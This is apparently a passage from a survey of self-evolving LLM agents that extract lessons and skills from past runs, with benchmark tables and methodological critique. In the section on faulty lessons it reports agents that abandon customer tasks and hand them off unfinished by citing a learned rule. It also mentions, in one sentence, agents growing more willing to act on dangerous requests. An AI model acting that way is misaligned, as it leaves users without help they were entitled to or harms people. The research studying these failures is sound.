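ACE's counts resemble ExpeL's votes, but they come from runs in which the agent had the entry available, rather than from a model's opinion of a rule. A model still judges what mattered in each run, without comparing it with a run that lacked the entry. A wrong entry can also stay in the playbook if it resembles no other, although a person reading the playbook could notice it if it had a high count of harmful uses.

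ACE can build a playbook before use or keep adding to it during use. This preserves detail but makes the prompt longer, because the agent reads the whole playbook. ACE thus returns to ExpeL's practice of showing everything, relying on newer models' ability to handle long prompts. Fang and colleagues, however, consider a single large document a drawback and prefer separate entries that the system can retrieve one by one.

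### Tips from successes, failures and recoveries

The system that Fang and colleagues built at IBM sorts its advice by the kind of run it came from. They illustrate the types with an online purchase:

- A **strategy tip** comes from a clean success. Before checkout, confirm that the cart, address and payment method are all in place.
- A **recovery tip** comes from a run that hit an error and overcame it. If checkout fails because there is no payment method, add one before trying again.
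- An **optimization tip** comes from a success that wasted effort. Empty the cart with the single command for that purpose instead of removing items one at a time.

When a run fails, a model traces the outcome back to the decision that caused it. In the March example, seven unpaid orders remain open because the agent earlier mistook the first page for the whole list. The system would then split the run into subtasks, such as finding the orders and cancelling them, and attach a tip to the finding subtask. The tip might be to request further pages until none remain. The system would store it with concrete steps, a description of when to apply it, a priority and a link to the original run.

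Tying tips to subtasks makes them specific and still reusable. A tip about collecting every page of orders would also apply to a request to list all of someone's songs. To find such overlaps, a model removes names and other details from the subtask descriptions, and the system groups descriptions that are nearly the same. A model then merges the tips in each group. Where two tips conflict, it keeps the one from a successful run. The system doesn't test whether tips help, so a bad tip is removed only when it conflicts with one from a successful run.

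Fang and colleagues collected tips from AppWorld's training and development tasks and tested a GPT-4.1 agent on the 168 ordinary test tasks. The test tasks come in scenarios of three similar tasks, and the agent completes a scenario only if it succeeds at all three.

| Tips and how the system chooses them | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| Whole-task tips, by similarity | 72.0 | 62.5 |
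| Subtask tips, by similarity | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| Subtask tips, chosen by a model | 73.2 | 64.3 |

With subtask tips chosen by a model, the agent completed only six more tasks but eight more scenarios, so the tips seem to have made it more consistent across versions of the same job. But with only 56 scenarios, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost seven percentage points. The study's most striking figure, a 149% relative increase on the hardest scenarios, is a rise from four to ten out of 21.

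The choice of tips mattered as much as their content. With whole-task tips from only the three most similar tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no tips. On the easiest training tasks, tips lowered its score from 100% to 94.4%.

Xu and colleagues deal with vagueness differently. Their system for repairing software stores each past repair at several levels of detail. In their example, an agent removes an "Add" button from a program, then discovers that users can still add items through a hidden shortcut. The lowest level records those steps. A middle level contains advice to check that the server also rejects the action, and the top level contains advice to enforce a restriction in every layer of a program. For a new problem, the system retrieves entries from different levels, and a model turns them into a plan.

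The plans raised an existing agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 75.8% to 81.0%, which meant it solved 26 more problems. The past repairs came from the same software project as the new problem, so the agent had the advantage of information about that project.

All these systems follow fixed rules about when to search the memory. In *Ask Only When Needed*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make that choice itself. During training, whenever the agent searches its memory, the system also runs the task from the same point without the search. The agent receives a reward if the search led to a better or shorter run and a penalty if it led to a worse one. This teaches the agent to skip the search when it can do the task as well without it, but it requires changing the model's weights, which most developers can't do with a commercial model.

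### Learning only from failures

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Harness*, describe a system that writes lessons only after failures. They argue that a failure exposes the agent's limits, while a success may contain little except details of one task. After each failed run, the agent proposes a lesson and describes when it applies, the evidence for it and how widely it might hold. A second model, the evolver, compares the proposals with the existing guidance. It can add a proposal, merge it with others, use it to revise an existing entry or skip it. Some entries become general advice and others apply to one type of task. The system picks a limited number of entries for each new task.

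With Claude Opus 4.6, Evo-Harness did better than the agent without memory on all five tests. Wei and colleagues also ran several older methods on the same tasks. These are success rates in percent on three of the tests, where TerminalBench-2 consists of command-line tasks and SWE-bench Lite of 300 software problems:

| Memory | TerminalBench-2 | SWE-bench Lite | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.7 | 72.7 |
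| Agent Workflow Memory | 62.9 | 62.7 | 70.9 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 60.7 | 63.0 | 72.1 |
| ACE | 61.8 | 63.7 | 72.7 |
| Evo-Harness | 73.0 | 67.0 | 77.0 |

The older methods made almost no difference. One reason may be that a strong model already has most of the knowledge they supply. Another may be that researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Evo-Harness's largest gain was on TerminalBench-2, where it solved nine more of the 89 tasks.

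Whether the guidance helped also depended on the model using it. On SWE-bench Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 70.7% without lessons, 75.3% with lessons it had written itself, and 76.0% with lessons written by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's own score fell from 58.0% to about 55.5% with lessons from either model.

Wei and colleagues also varied the feedback available after each task:

| Feedback | CL-Bench (%) | SWE-bench Lite (%) |
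|---|---|---|
| No memory | 29.5 | 63.7 |
| The model's own verdict | 28.0 | 61.7 |
| Pass or fail from the test | 29.9 | 67.3 |
| Detailed errors from the test | 34.0 | 67.0 |

CL-Bench tests whether a model can apply rules and procedures that it has just read. On both tests, the agent did worse with lessons based on its own verdicts than with no lessons. This seems to contradict the ReasoningBank results, since that agent also judged itself. The two systems differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that Evo-Harness reflects only on runs labelled as failures. If the model marks a failed run as a success, as it might with the March orders, the system learns nothing, and if it marks a successful run as a failure, the system learns to avoid something that worked. ReasoningBank gets at least some lessons from runs that really succeeded.

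In practice, detailed feedback is often unavailable. A programming agent can run tests, but nobody gives the shop agent a list of the orders it missed. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work without any verdict on the run. The system goes through a run's observations and records which steps demonstrably worked and which requirements remain open. If the shop agent had looked at the number of matching orders, the record would show that some were left. Liu and colleagues have tested this only on second attempts at the same task, where success rose by 7 to 22 points over the first attempt, depending on the model.

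### Changes that must pass a test

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a new lesson improves the agent before putting it into use, which none of the systems described so far does. It treats a skill as something to train. The skill is a single document of roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens that goes into the prompt for every task of one kind, such as work with spreadsheets. A second model, the optimizer, edits the document while the agent's model stays frozen.

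Yang and colleagues divide the available tasks into three sets. The training tasks supply experience, the validation tasks decide which edits to keep, and the test tasks serve only for the final score. In each round, the agent attempts a batch of training tasks, usually 40. The optimizer reads the failures and successes in separate small groups, so that it can look for mistakes that recur, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. It then ranks the proposals and applies only the best few, at most four by default. The agent attempts the validation tasks with the changed document s′, and the system keeps it only if

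mean validation score with s′ > mean validation score with the current document s

A tied score isn't enough for the system to accept a change. When it rejects a change, it records the edits and the drop in score, and gives the optimizer this record for the rest of that pass through the training tasks. After each pass, the system compares the old and new documents on the same sample of tasks to see what has improved or got worse.

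SkillOpt applies the same test to deletions and replacements, so it can remove bad advice as well as add good advice. The limit on edits keeps each version close to the last, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the score.

The March run would have no effect by itself. If several runs in the batch had stopped after the first page of a list, the optimizer might propose an instruction to check for further pages. The system would keep the instruction only if the agent then did better on the validation tasks. If none of those tasks involved a long list, the instruction would be unlikely to raise the score, and the system would probably reject it even though it was good. ReasoningBank would have stored the lesson after one failure if its judge had detected the failure.

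With GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, and no tools beyond those built into each test, the success rates in percent were:

| Test | No skill | Skill written by people | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA (images of documents) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.6 | 38.4 | 66.9 |
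| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.8 | 95.5 |

The average rises from 58.8% to 82.3%. Instructions written by people provide about 15 of the 23.5 points gained, so much of the improvement on spreadsheets and documents comes from having any good instructions. But people's instructions barely helped in mathematics. In a separate experiment, a skill trained on a single mathematics example reached 59.1%. One example can't teach much mathematics, so the skill probably provided a general way of approaching the questions.

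The final documents resulted from only one to four accepted edits. Yang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the training. Without the record of rejected edits, the spreadsheet score fell from 77.5% to 72.9%. Without the comparison after each pass and the optimizer's notes to itself, it fell to 55.0%.

The validation test requires many games and is imperfect. For ALFWorld, SkillOpt learned from 39 training games but used 140 to validate each change, and every one needed a reliable score. A change can pass with just one extra success among those 140, so some edits will pass by luck. Qiyan Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in an agent that kept a skill after a tiny gain in reward. These lucky passes don't inflate the final results, because the 134 test games are separate.

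Like ExpeL, SkillOpt stops learning before use begins. For it to learn more, a developer would have to collect new scored tasks and repeat the training. *TeleTune* (2026) reduces that work by validating its edits against recorded runs instead of running the agent in its environment again. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) makes edits easier to reverse by dividing a skill into parts that the system can test and restore separately. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) independently tests SkillOpt, ReasoningBank and Evo-Harness.

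### Scoring each lesson

SkillOpt's test applies to a whole document, so a harmless but useless instruction can pass along with a good one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, estimate the value of individual lessons instead. For each training task, their agent makes several attempts with retrieved lessons and several without. Each attempt receives a loss, which is lower for better runs:

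loss = (1 − success) + (1 − process quality)

Success is 1 or 0. Process quality falls when a run is long, repeats itself, contains invalid actions or goes wrong early. The advantage A of the lessons is the average loss without them minus the average loss with them, after some adjustments for scale and for the rate of failure. The system then updates each lesson's usefulness u:

u ← (1 − β)u + βA

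The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest comparison counts. If a lesson has a usefulness of 0.2, β is 0.5, and the new comparison gives an advantage of −0.4, the lesson's usefulness drops to −0.1. For later tasks, the system ranks lessons by both similarity and usefulness, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A bad lesson gradually stops appearing, though the system doesn't delete it.

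ExpeL's votes lacked this comparison. The comparison still can't fully separate the effects of lessons that the agent received together, because they all get credit for the same runs. It also doubles the number of attempts during training.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method raised average success from 74.9% to 90.8% on ALFWorld's unseen games and from 42.3% to 79.7% on WebShop. These gains can't all be attributed to scoring the lessons, because the agent also received successful runs from similar tasks during the test. MemRL, which stores whole runs instead of lessons, reached 90.3% and 73.7% on the same two tests.

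## Whether agents use the rules they are given

An agent can do better with rules in its prompt without acting on them, because the same prompt may also contain past runs to copy or an instruction to think before each step. To test whether the rules themselves make the difference, Weixiang Zhao and colleagues altered agents' memories and measured the effect on their success rates. They call an agent faithful to its experience if its decisions causally depend on that experience, meaning that changing the experience changes what the agent does.

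### Seven ways to alter a memory

Weixiang Zhao and colleagues distinguish raw experience (past runs shown as they happened) from condensed experience (rules, lessons and summaries drawn from those runs). ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give the agent both kinds, while ReasoningBank gives it only lessons. Zhao and colleagues also tested G-Memory (2025), which gives a team of agents one shared memory. The team receives short insights and two sets of past runs, one that people curated in advance and one that the team recorded while working.

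In the example printed in the paper, an ExpeL agent has to find out why a Russian grand duke's wife died. Its memory contains a run about which of two men died first, a courtier or a painter. In that run, the agent searched for both men and compared the dates. The memory also contains a rule to look up a person's exact name when search results conflict. The researchers changed these in seven ways:

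| Memory | Change | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Past run | Emptied | Only the line introducing the examples remains |
| Past run | Shuffled | The verdict that the answer is correct comes before the first search |
| Past run | Irrelevant | The run contains searches for two mathematicians |
| Rules | Emptied | Only the line introducing the rules remains |
| Rules | Corrupted | Error markers replace or interrupt some of the words |
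| Rules | Irrelevant | One "rule" is "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Rules | Filler | Dots, asterisks and dollar signs replace the text |

They also removed each kind of memory completely, including the line that introduces it. In all, they used 13 models and nine tests, though not in every combination. The tests were HotpotQA, FEVER, ALFWorld, WebShop, WebArena and four others covering graduate-level science, engineering, competition mathematics and a number puzzle.

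### Past runs mattered more than rules

With GPT-4o, both ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet did much worse on most tests when the researchers removed or emptied the past runs. Corrupting the rules, replacing them with filler or removing them made little difference. On the science and engineering questions, however, past runs and rules had similar effects.

G-Memory's results on ALFWorld show how large the gap could be. These are success rates with Qwen3-235B, a large open model:

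| Memory | Success (%) | Games completed out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.4 | 105 |
| Insights replaced with filler | 77.6 | 104 |
| Team's own past runs emptied | 71.6 | 96 |
| Curated runs replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 | 64 |

The filler reduced the number of games won by one, and the irrelevant runs reduced it by 41. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the G-Memory tests with GPT-5.2.

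ReasoningBank gives its agent lessons but no past runs to copy. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four WebArena sites tested. Surprisingly, corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons and filler all worked nearly as well as the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. Results were similar with two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro. Placebo thoughts had given a similar result for ReAct with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

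Weixiang Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion weights, each of which wrote its own rules. The larger models succeeded more often, and presumably wrote better rules, but they were just as insensitive to changes in those rules as the smaller ones.

### Vague rules

Weixiang Zhao and colleagues propose that one cause is that many rules are too general to guide an action. As evidence, they collected WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. They sorted these failures into three types: distraction from the goal, reliance on a remembered procedure that didn't fit the page, and jumping to a conclusion without checking. Depending on the site, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of the failures with Qwen3-32B and 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

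In one case, a shopper asked how much refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent had a stored lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It followed the lesson, reported a visible total of $2,126.32 and failed. Without lessons, it opened an order, reported $365.42 and succeeded, according to the evaluation.

That success is doubtful because the evaluator seems to have accepted a wrong answer. The agent had opened order 170, which another example in the same paper dates to May 17, 2023, so the order can't have been cancelled in 2022.

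The failure is also poor evidence that agents ignore vague advice, because the agent followed a fairly specific lesson. The same is true of a case about Anker chargers. The agent typed the name into the search box without pressing Enter, saw unrelated products, applied a lesson about what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user there were no such chargers. Both lessons influenced the agent, but they were harmful.

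Instructions written by people provide better evidence that content matters. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, that compared agents with and without curated skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and harness. The skills raised the average score by 16.6 points, although scores fell on 13 tasks. Skills that the model had written itself did not work as well. Agents can therefore use written guidance, and part of the problem is probably what models write down.

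### Preference for the current run

Another proposed cause is that models rely too heavily on the most recent text. To test this, the researchers divided ExpeL's prompts into instructions, rules, past runs and the current run, and estimated how much each part influenced the output. A model represents each token i as a list of numbers, eᵢ. The gradient ∂L/∂eᵢ measures how much a small change in those numbers would change the model's loss L, its error in predicting the output. For a part of the prompt with n tokens,

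influence = (‖∂L/∂e₁‖ + … + ‖∂L/∂eₙ‖) ÷ n

where ‖ ‖ denotes the size of the gradient. This is a cheaper approximation of a method that also uses the model's attention. In Qwen3 models of all the sizes tested, the rules had little influence and past runs a moderate amount. The current run dominated in the later layers of the network.

However, Weixiang Zhao and colleagues measured this only immediately before the agent's final action. By then, a rule about where to find a pan has had its effect, and any plan the agent based on it is already part of the current run. A measurement at the first step might have given a different result.

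*Experience Rot* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Agents worked through tasks with an online service that then changed, so their earlier commands in the conversation were out of date. The system prompt included an instruction to check the documentation before writing anything. Agents followed it 98% of the time in an earlier task but only 4% in the final one. The rule was the same, but by the final task the conversation contained examples of the old usage. The agents may also have made the reasonable mistake of thinking that one look at the documentation was enough.

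Models can also fail to use raw records. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a model failed on 54% of the relevant tasks even though the answer was in its context. It recovered a unique code planted in the memory in all 22 trials, so it could find things there. Recognising that a stored fact is relevant to the question seems to be harder than finding a string.

### Tasks the model can already do

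Weixiang Zhao and colleagues also suggest that memory has little effect when a model already has the knowledge it needs. They tested ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on 100 questions from each of two datasets that, like HotpotQA, require combining facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it answered 62 correctly with its memory unchanged and 63 to 65 with its memory altered, depending on the alteration. On MuSiQue, it answered 48 correctly with its memory unchanged and 43 to 47 with it altered. With samples this small, these differences could all be due to chance. Altering the past runs had no more effect than altering the rules.

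This may explain why ExpeL's rules helped gpt-3.5-turbo more on HotpotQA in 2023. A newer model may already search the way those rules recommend.

*SkillCenter* (2026) tests the explanation by controlling what the model knows. It first compared agents given retrieved skills with agents given irrelevant skills of the same length, and the retrieved skills never did better. It then used tasks that depended on conventions documented only in a particular skill. The right skill was decisive on these tasks, but only when the model did not already know the convention.

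### What an unchanged success rate can hide

The study's design rules out several simple explanations. ReasoningBank's agent had no past runs, so they can't have overshadowed its lessons. The filler kept the layout of the prompt, so its results don't come from a missing section. The pattern also appeared in several systems and in both strong and weak models.

An agent might still be right to ignore a rule. For example, a remark about art doesn't help an agent search Wikipedia for a grand duke's wife. An agent that ignores its rules should do about as well as one with no rules. This was roughly true of ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, where removing the rules also had little effect. Those results may mean only that the rules added little to the past runs. Andrew Zhao and colleagues had earlier found something similar on ALFWorld, where adding rules to retrieved runs raised success by only four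 points, an effect too small to detect reliably in 134 games.

This explanation doesn't work for ReasoningBank, whose agent did worse with no lessons than with nonsense in their place. Something else in that part of the prompt must have helped. A likely candidate is the instruction to discuss each lesson before acting. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) shows that this instruction is part of the text that introduces the lessons. If the researchers kept that text when they replaced the lessons with nonsense, as their description implies, the agent was still told to deliberate. Removing the whole section would have removed the instruction too. A prompt that asked for the same deliberation without mentioning lessons would test this.

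Irrelevant text doesn't generally seem to help agents. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three coding models a passage about dumplings, sunny weather and a cat on a sofa in place of useful experience. Each model's solve rate was 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), agents passed 68.3% of tasks without a skill, 66.9% with guidance on office supplies and 67.5% with a real skill. All of these differences could be due to chance, so neither the extra text nor the skill's content had a measurable benefit.

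The comparison between runs and rules is also uneven. The irrelevant run in the printed example has a question about the birthplace of a singer's father, followed by searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes". An agent that imitates it will go wrong, whereas a remark about art is harmless. The corrupted rules also remain mostly readable, although the researchers say the corruption included reversed causes and altered conditions. A fairer counterpart to a bad run would be a bad rule, such as never checking a person's name.

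On ALFWorld, past runs also show the agent which commands exist. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, agents often failed when their exemplars lacked a necessary command. Agents may therefore depend on raw experience partly because they need basic instructions. If the prompt listed every command, they might depend on past runs much less.

Success rate also misses changes in behavior that don't affect the outcome, and gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. The WebArena failures that Weixiang Zhao and colleagues collected suggest that lessons can have such offsetting effects. Lessons made the results worse on those tasks but raised the average on every site. Replacing the lessons with filler could prevent those failures but also lose the gains, leaving the success rate about the same.

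*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) shows that a success rate can miss much of what an agent does. When researchers replaced a summary of the agent's situation with invented, irrelevant facts, the agent made between 3 and 23 more retrieval calls in each of 20 runs, but the number of actions it executed didn't change. An agent can also become less safe without becoming less successful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Weixiang Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that experience from harmless tasks can make agents more likely to act on dangerous requests they should refuse.

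A better way to test whether an agent uses a rule is to look for the specific behavior the rule should produce. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a test that keeps, removes or corrects a lesson a person has confirmed to be wrong, while leaving the agent's other memories in place. Annotators who don't know which version the agent received then check whether it made the error that the wrong lesson would cause.

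The unchanged success rates are therefore good evidence that the exact content of many rules contributed little to average success, but weaker evidence that agents ignored the rules.

### Making rules more specific

Several systems from 2026 are designed to write or select rules that an agent can act on. The instructions for extracting lessons in *Memory as Belief* (2026) prohibit vague advice and require a concrete check or action. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has the model record when each insight applies and when it does not, and link its decisions to the parts of the run that support them.

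*InsightEmb* (2026) changes which insights the agent retrieves. For a task about electrical conductors in a science game, ordinary retrieval returned the statement that conductors let electricity pass through them, which is on topic but gives the agent no next steps. InsightEmb returned an instruction to test for conductivity by connecting the object to a circuit, seeing whether the bulb lights up and recording the result.

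*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) tests whether the content of such advice affects success. The agent completed 75% of 100 ALFWorld tasks with relevant facts and skills, and 58% with randomly chosen ones of similar length. The paper's system, MemCryst, revises its skills based on how the agent uses them. An early skill for examining an object under a lamp applied when the agent could see a lamp or had picked up the object. The revised version requires both. ExpeL's rule about physically interacting with things lacks this kind of condition.

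A difference of 17 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, so the content of condensed memories can matter. But part of the difference may be harm from the random memories because, unlike filler, a skill for some other task could mislead the agent.

The form of the advice can affect how well agents perform, even when it comes from the same runs. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills derived from past runs, 55.9% with workflows derived from the same runs, and 59.1% with neither. The skills mainly gave agents a procedure to follow, and they supplied missing facts in only 4.5% of cases.

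### Checking whether agents follow rules

A low success rate can come from a bad rule or from an agent that ignores a good one. *SkillAxe* (2026) tries to separate the two. A model extracts the rules from a skill and selects those relevant to the task. It gives each relevant rule i a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3 for importance, a score gᵢ for how clear the rule is, and a score aᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well the agent followed it. Then

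compliance = Σ wᵢgᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Suppose the agent from the March example has a critical rule to check for further pages and a minor one to report how many orders it cancelled. Both are clearly worded, so g = 1 for each. The agent ignores the critical rule and follows the minor one, so its compliance is (3 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.25. The score leaves out rules that don't apply to the task, such as one about editing product descriptions. A vague rule that does apply lowers the score even if the agent follows it, because g appears only in the numerator. SkillAxe therefore also estimates how far the skill itself was at fault.

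If the rule was good and the agent ignored it, a developer can make the rule more prominent. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes rewriting a skill to emphasise the instruction the agent missed and then repeating the task. In one case, the agent had tried to read a file's metadata without first loading the required reader, so the new version made the loading step explicit. *SIGIL* (2026) turns a skill into a program structure that can control the order of the steps. It still measures the share of applicable requirements that the run met, because building a step into a program doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches it.

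In some systems the agent sees only a short description of each skill and has to open the full text itself. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) finds that in investment banking and law, agents opened a workflow skill in all five runs on only 28% to 47% of tasks. But in every condition tested, most failures came after the agent had opened a relevant skill, so getting agents to open skills more often would not be enough.

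### Asking for experience when it is needed

When an agent receives past experience may matter as much as how that experience is worded. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Weixiang Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced ExpWeaver, which lets a ReAct agent ask for past experience after it writes a thought and before it chooses an action. ExpWeaver does not change the memory. With most of the models and memory systems they tested, it worked better than supplying experience once at the start or at every step.

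They then checked whether the experience itself helped. In one version, the agent asked but received nothing. In another, it received experience at random steps, about as often as it would have asked. These are success rates on ALFWorld, in percent:

| Model and memory | Experience when asked | Nothing when asked | Experience at random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
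| Qwen3-32B, G-Memory | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, G-Memory | 88.8 | 85.8 | 81.3 |

Withholding the experience lowered the score in all 12 such comparisons, counting those on WebShop and HotpotQA. In ten of them, providing experience at random steps led to a lower score than providing none. Some of the differences are small, but together they suggest that the content of the experience affects the agent, for better or worse depending on when the agent receives it. G-Memory also supplies past runs, so only the ReasoningBank results show the effect of lessons alone.

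The agents mostly asked for help at the first step, and sometimes again after failing to find an object. They tended to ask when the entropy of their output was high. Stronger models rarely asked. With ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B asked on average 2.17 times per ALFWorld game, while GPT-5.2 asked 0.00 times on all three tests. Any improvement in GPT-5.2's score over having no memory must therefore have come from the sentence offering help, or from chance.

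Some models may do better without memory. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) reports that an agent using the newer GPT-6 Luna did worse with ReasoningBank than without memory on both ALFWorld and WebShop. The model evidently didn't ignore the memory completely, since its results changed.

Training can help an agent time its requests for experience. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld under each arrangement. The model that could ask for experience scored 5.3 points higher than the one that received it at the start and 8.0 points higher than the one that received it at every step. Its reward depended only on completing the task, so these gains don't show that it learned to follow the lessons it asked for.

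*ExpHarness* (2026) keeps the agent's model frozen and trains the component that selects memories. For each task, the system runs the agent with and without the selected memories, and the reward includes the difference between the two scores. The reward also includes a bonus for a high score with memory, so the component can be rewarded for memories that the agent ignored.

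## Whether learned rules help on new tasks

A lesson that an agent follows can be useless outside the task that produced it. Suppose the shop agent that missed the second page of March orders writes down that lists can run over several pages. If the lesson lets it finish the March job on a second attempt, that is repair. If the lesson helps with another job in the same shop, such as listing every customer who returned a product, the agent has improved on a held-out task. If it helps on a different kind of site or with a different model, the lesson has transferred.

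Repair is the easiest of these to achieve, and it can look like general learning. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times through the same 165 GAIA questions and updated its memory after each one. The share of questions it had solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 67.9% and then 74.5%. But an agent with no memory would also solve more questions in three tries, and the experiment didn't include one as a control. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't measure generalization.

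### Learning from failures alone

Weixiang Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured repair and held-out success separately in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, published in October 2026. Their agents started with an empty memory S and changed it only after failures. If τₜ is the trajectory on task t and U is the system's procedure for writing lessons, then

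- after a success: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁
- after a failure: Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Neither the agent nor the model that wrote the lessons learned whether a run had succeeded, or even that only failures reached the memory.

The researchers tested ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness with ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, though not in every combination. For each model, they chose tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop, and corrected versions of τ²-Bench and WebArena that the model had failed three times in a row without memory. After each change to the memory, the agent retried the tasks that had led to the change. It also periodically attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks.

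On the four WebArena sites, agents with ReasoningBank succeeded on 3.5% to 15.4% of retries of tasks they had failed. Some of these successes may have been luck, because an agent can fail a task several times and still succeed on the next attempt.

On held-out tasks, most agents finished about where they had started or lower. These are some of the results, with success rates for WebArena and average scores for WebShop, both out of 100:

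| Model and system | Test | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | WebArena forum | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, ReasoningBank | WebArena forum | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | WebArena shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

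The forum test has only 27 held-out tasks, so Qwen3.5-4B's drop is from seven tasks to two. The last row is one of the few clear improvements. SkillOpt's scores also fluctuated less than the other two systems' scores, probably because its validation test gave it some information about success that the others lacked.

More experience didn't help when the researchers extended the ALFWorld run to 800 tasks for three models. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness got worse on held-out games, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off, although both kept repairing some of their failures.

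The test was harsh because the agents learned only from tasks they had failed three times, while the held-out tasks were an ordinary mix. Lessons from very hard games may not have helped much on average ones. Real agents can also learn from their successes. But the setting resembles an agent's first weeks in an unfamiliar job, when it fails often and nobody tells it why.

### Four kinds of faulty lesson

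To find out what went wrong, Weixiang Zhao and colleagues had three annotators compare lessons with the failed runs behind them. The annotators found four kinds of fault, and one lesson could have several. The rates are the shares of reviewed memory updates with each fault, across the combinations of model, system and test they examined:

| Fault | Example | Share of updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False success: the lesson recommends something that contributed to the failure | An agent had to look at a statue under a lamp. It spent 20 steps on drawers, found the statue on a shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. The lesson praises the exhaustive search. | 20–44 |
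| Wrong cause: the lesson overlooks or invents the reason for the failure | An agent opened a shop category with a similar name to the one requested. The lesson recommends checking the page's labels, which the agent had already done. | 25–53 |
| Distortion: the lesson drops a condition | An agent had to go back from a results page before starting a new search. The lesson tells it always to go back from a results page, so it could never open a product. | 20–35 |
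| Harmful guidance: the lesson turns a mistaken judgement into an instruction | An agent couldn't get a customer to find a phone setting. The lesson tells it to hand the case to a human after three failed explanations. | 23–43 |

Evo-Harness made fewer of these errors with GPT-5.6 Sol than with Qwen3.5-27B in ten of twelve comparisons. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, each type of error appeared in at least a fifth of the lessons on nearly every test.

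The high rate of false success comes partly from the design, because a model that knew the statue run had failed would be less likely to praise the search. However, ReasoningBank's own judge also makes mistakes in normal use.

The lesson about handing over cases appears to have done harm in later runs. In one, a customer asked which buttons to press to turn on data roaming. The agent was about to explain, but then cited the lesson and transferred the customer with six required actions still undone. In another, the agent told a customer to look in the phone's menus for "run_speed_test", a tool's internal name. When the customer couldn't find it, the agent cited the lesson and gave up. Nobody reran these tasks without the lesson, so they might have failed anyway. But both agents clearly read the lesson and acted on it, even though agents have often been found to ignore their rules.

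Removing the faulty lessons did not solve the problem. In five combinations of model, system and test, Weixiang Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct. Repair improved a little in all five, but in four of them the final score on held-out tasks was no higher than that of an agent with no experience. The researchers say the correct lessons were still tied to particular steps and conditions of the original task.

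### Successes taught more than explanations of failure

Weixiang Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the restrictions one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B. They first let agents learn from successful runs instead of failed ones. This raised held-out scores more than learning from failures did, and it gave the best final result on all four WebArena sites. Learning from a mixture of successes and failures also helped, but generally less.

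Telling the agent what it had done wrong helped less than this, even though the feedback could be very detailed. On τ²-Bench, the feedback listed the actions the agent should have taken, including the order number and the new address. Letting the agent return to a failed task and experiment for 10 more turns also brought limited gains, and allowing 20 turns instead added little.

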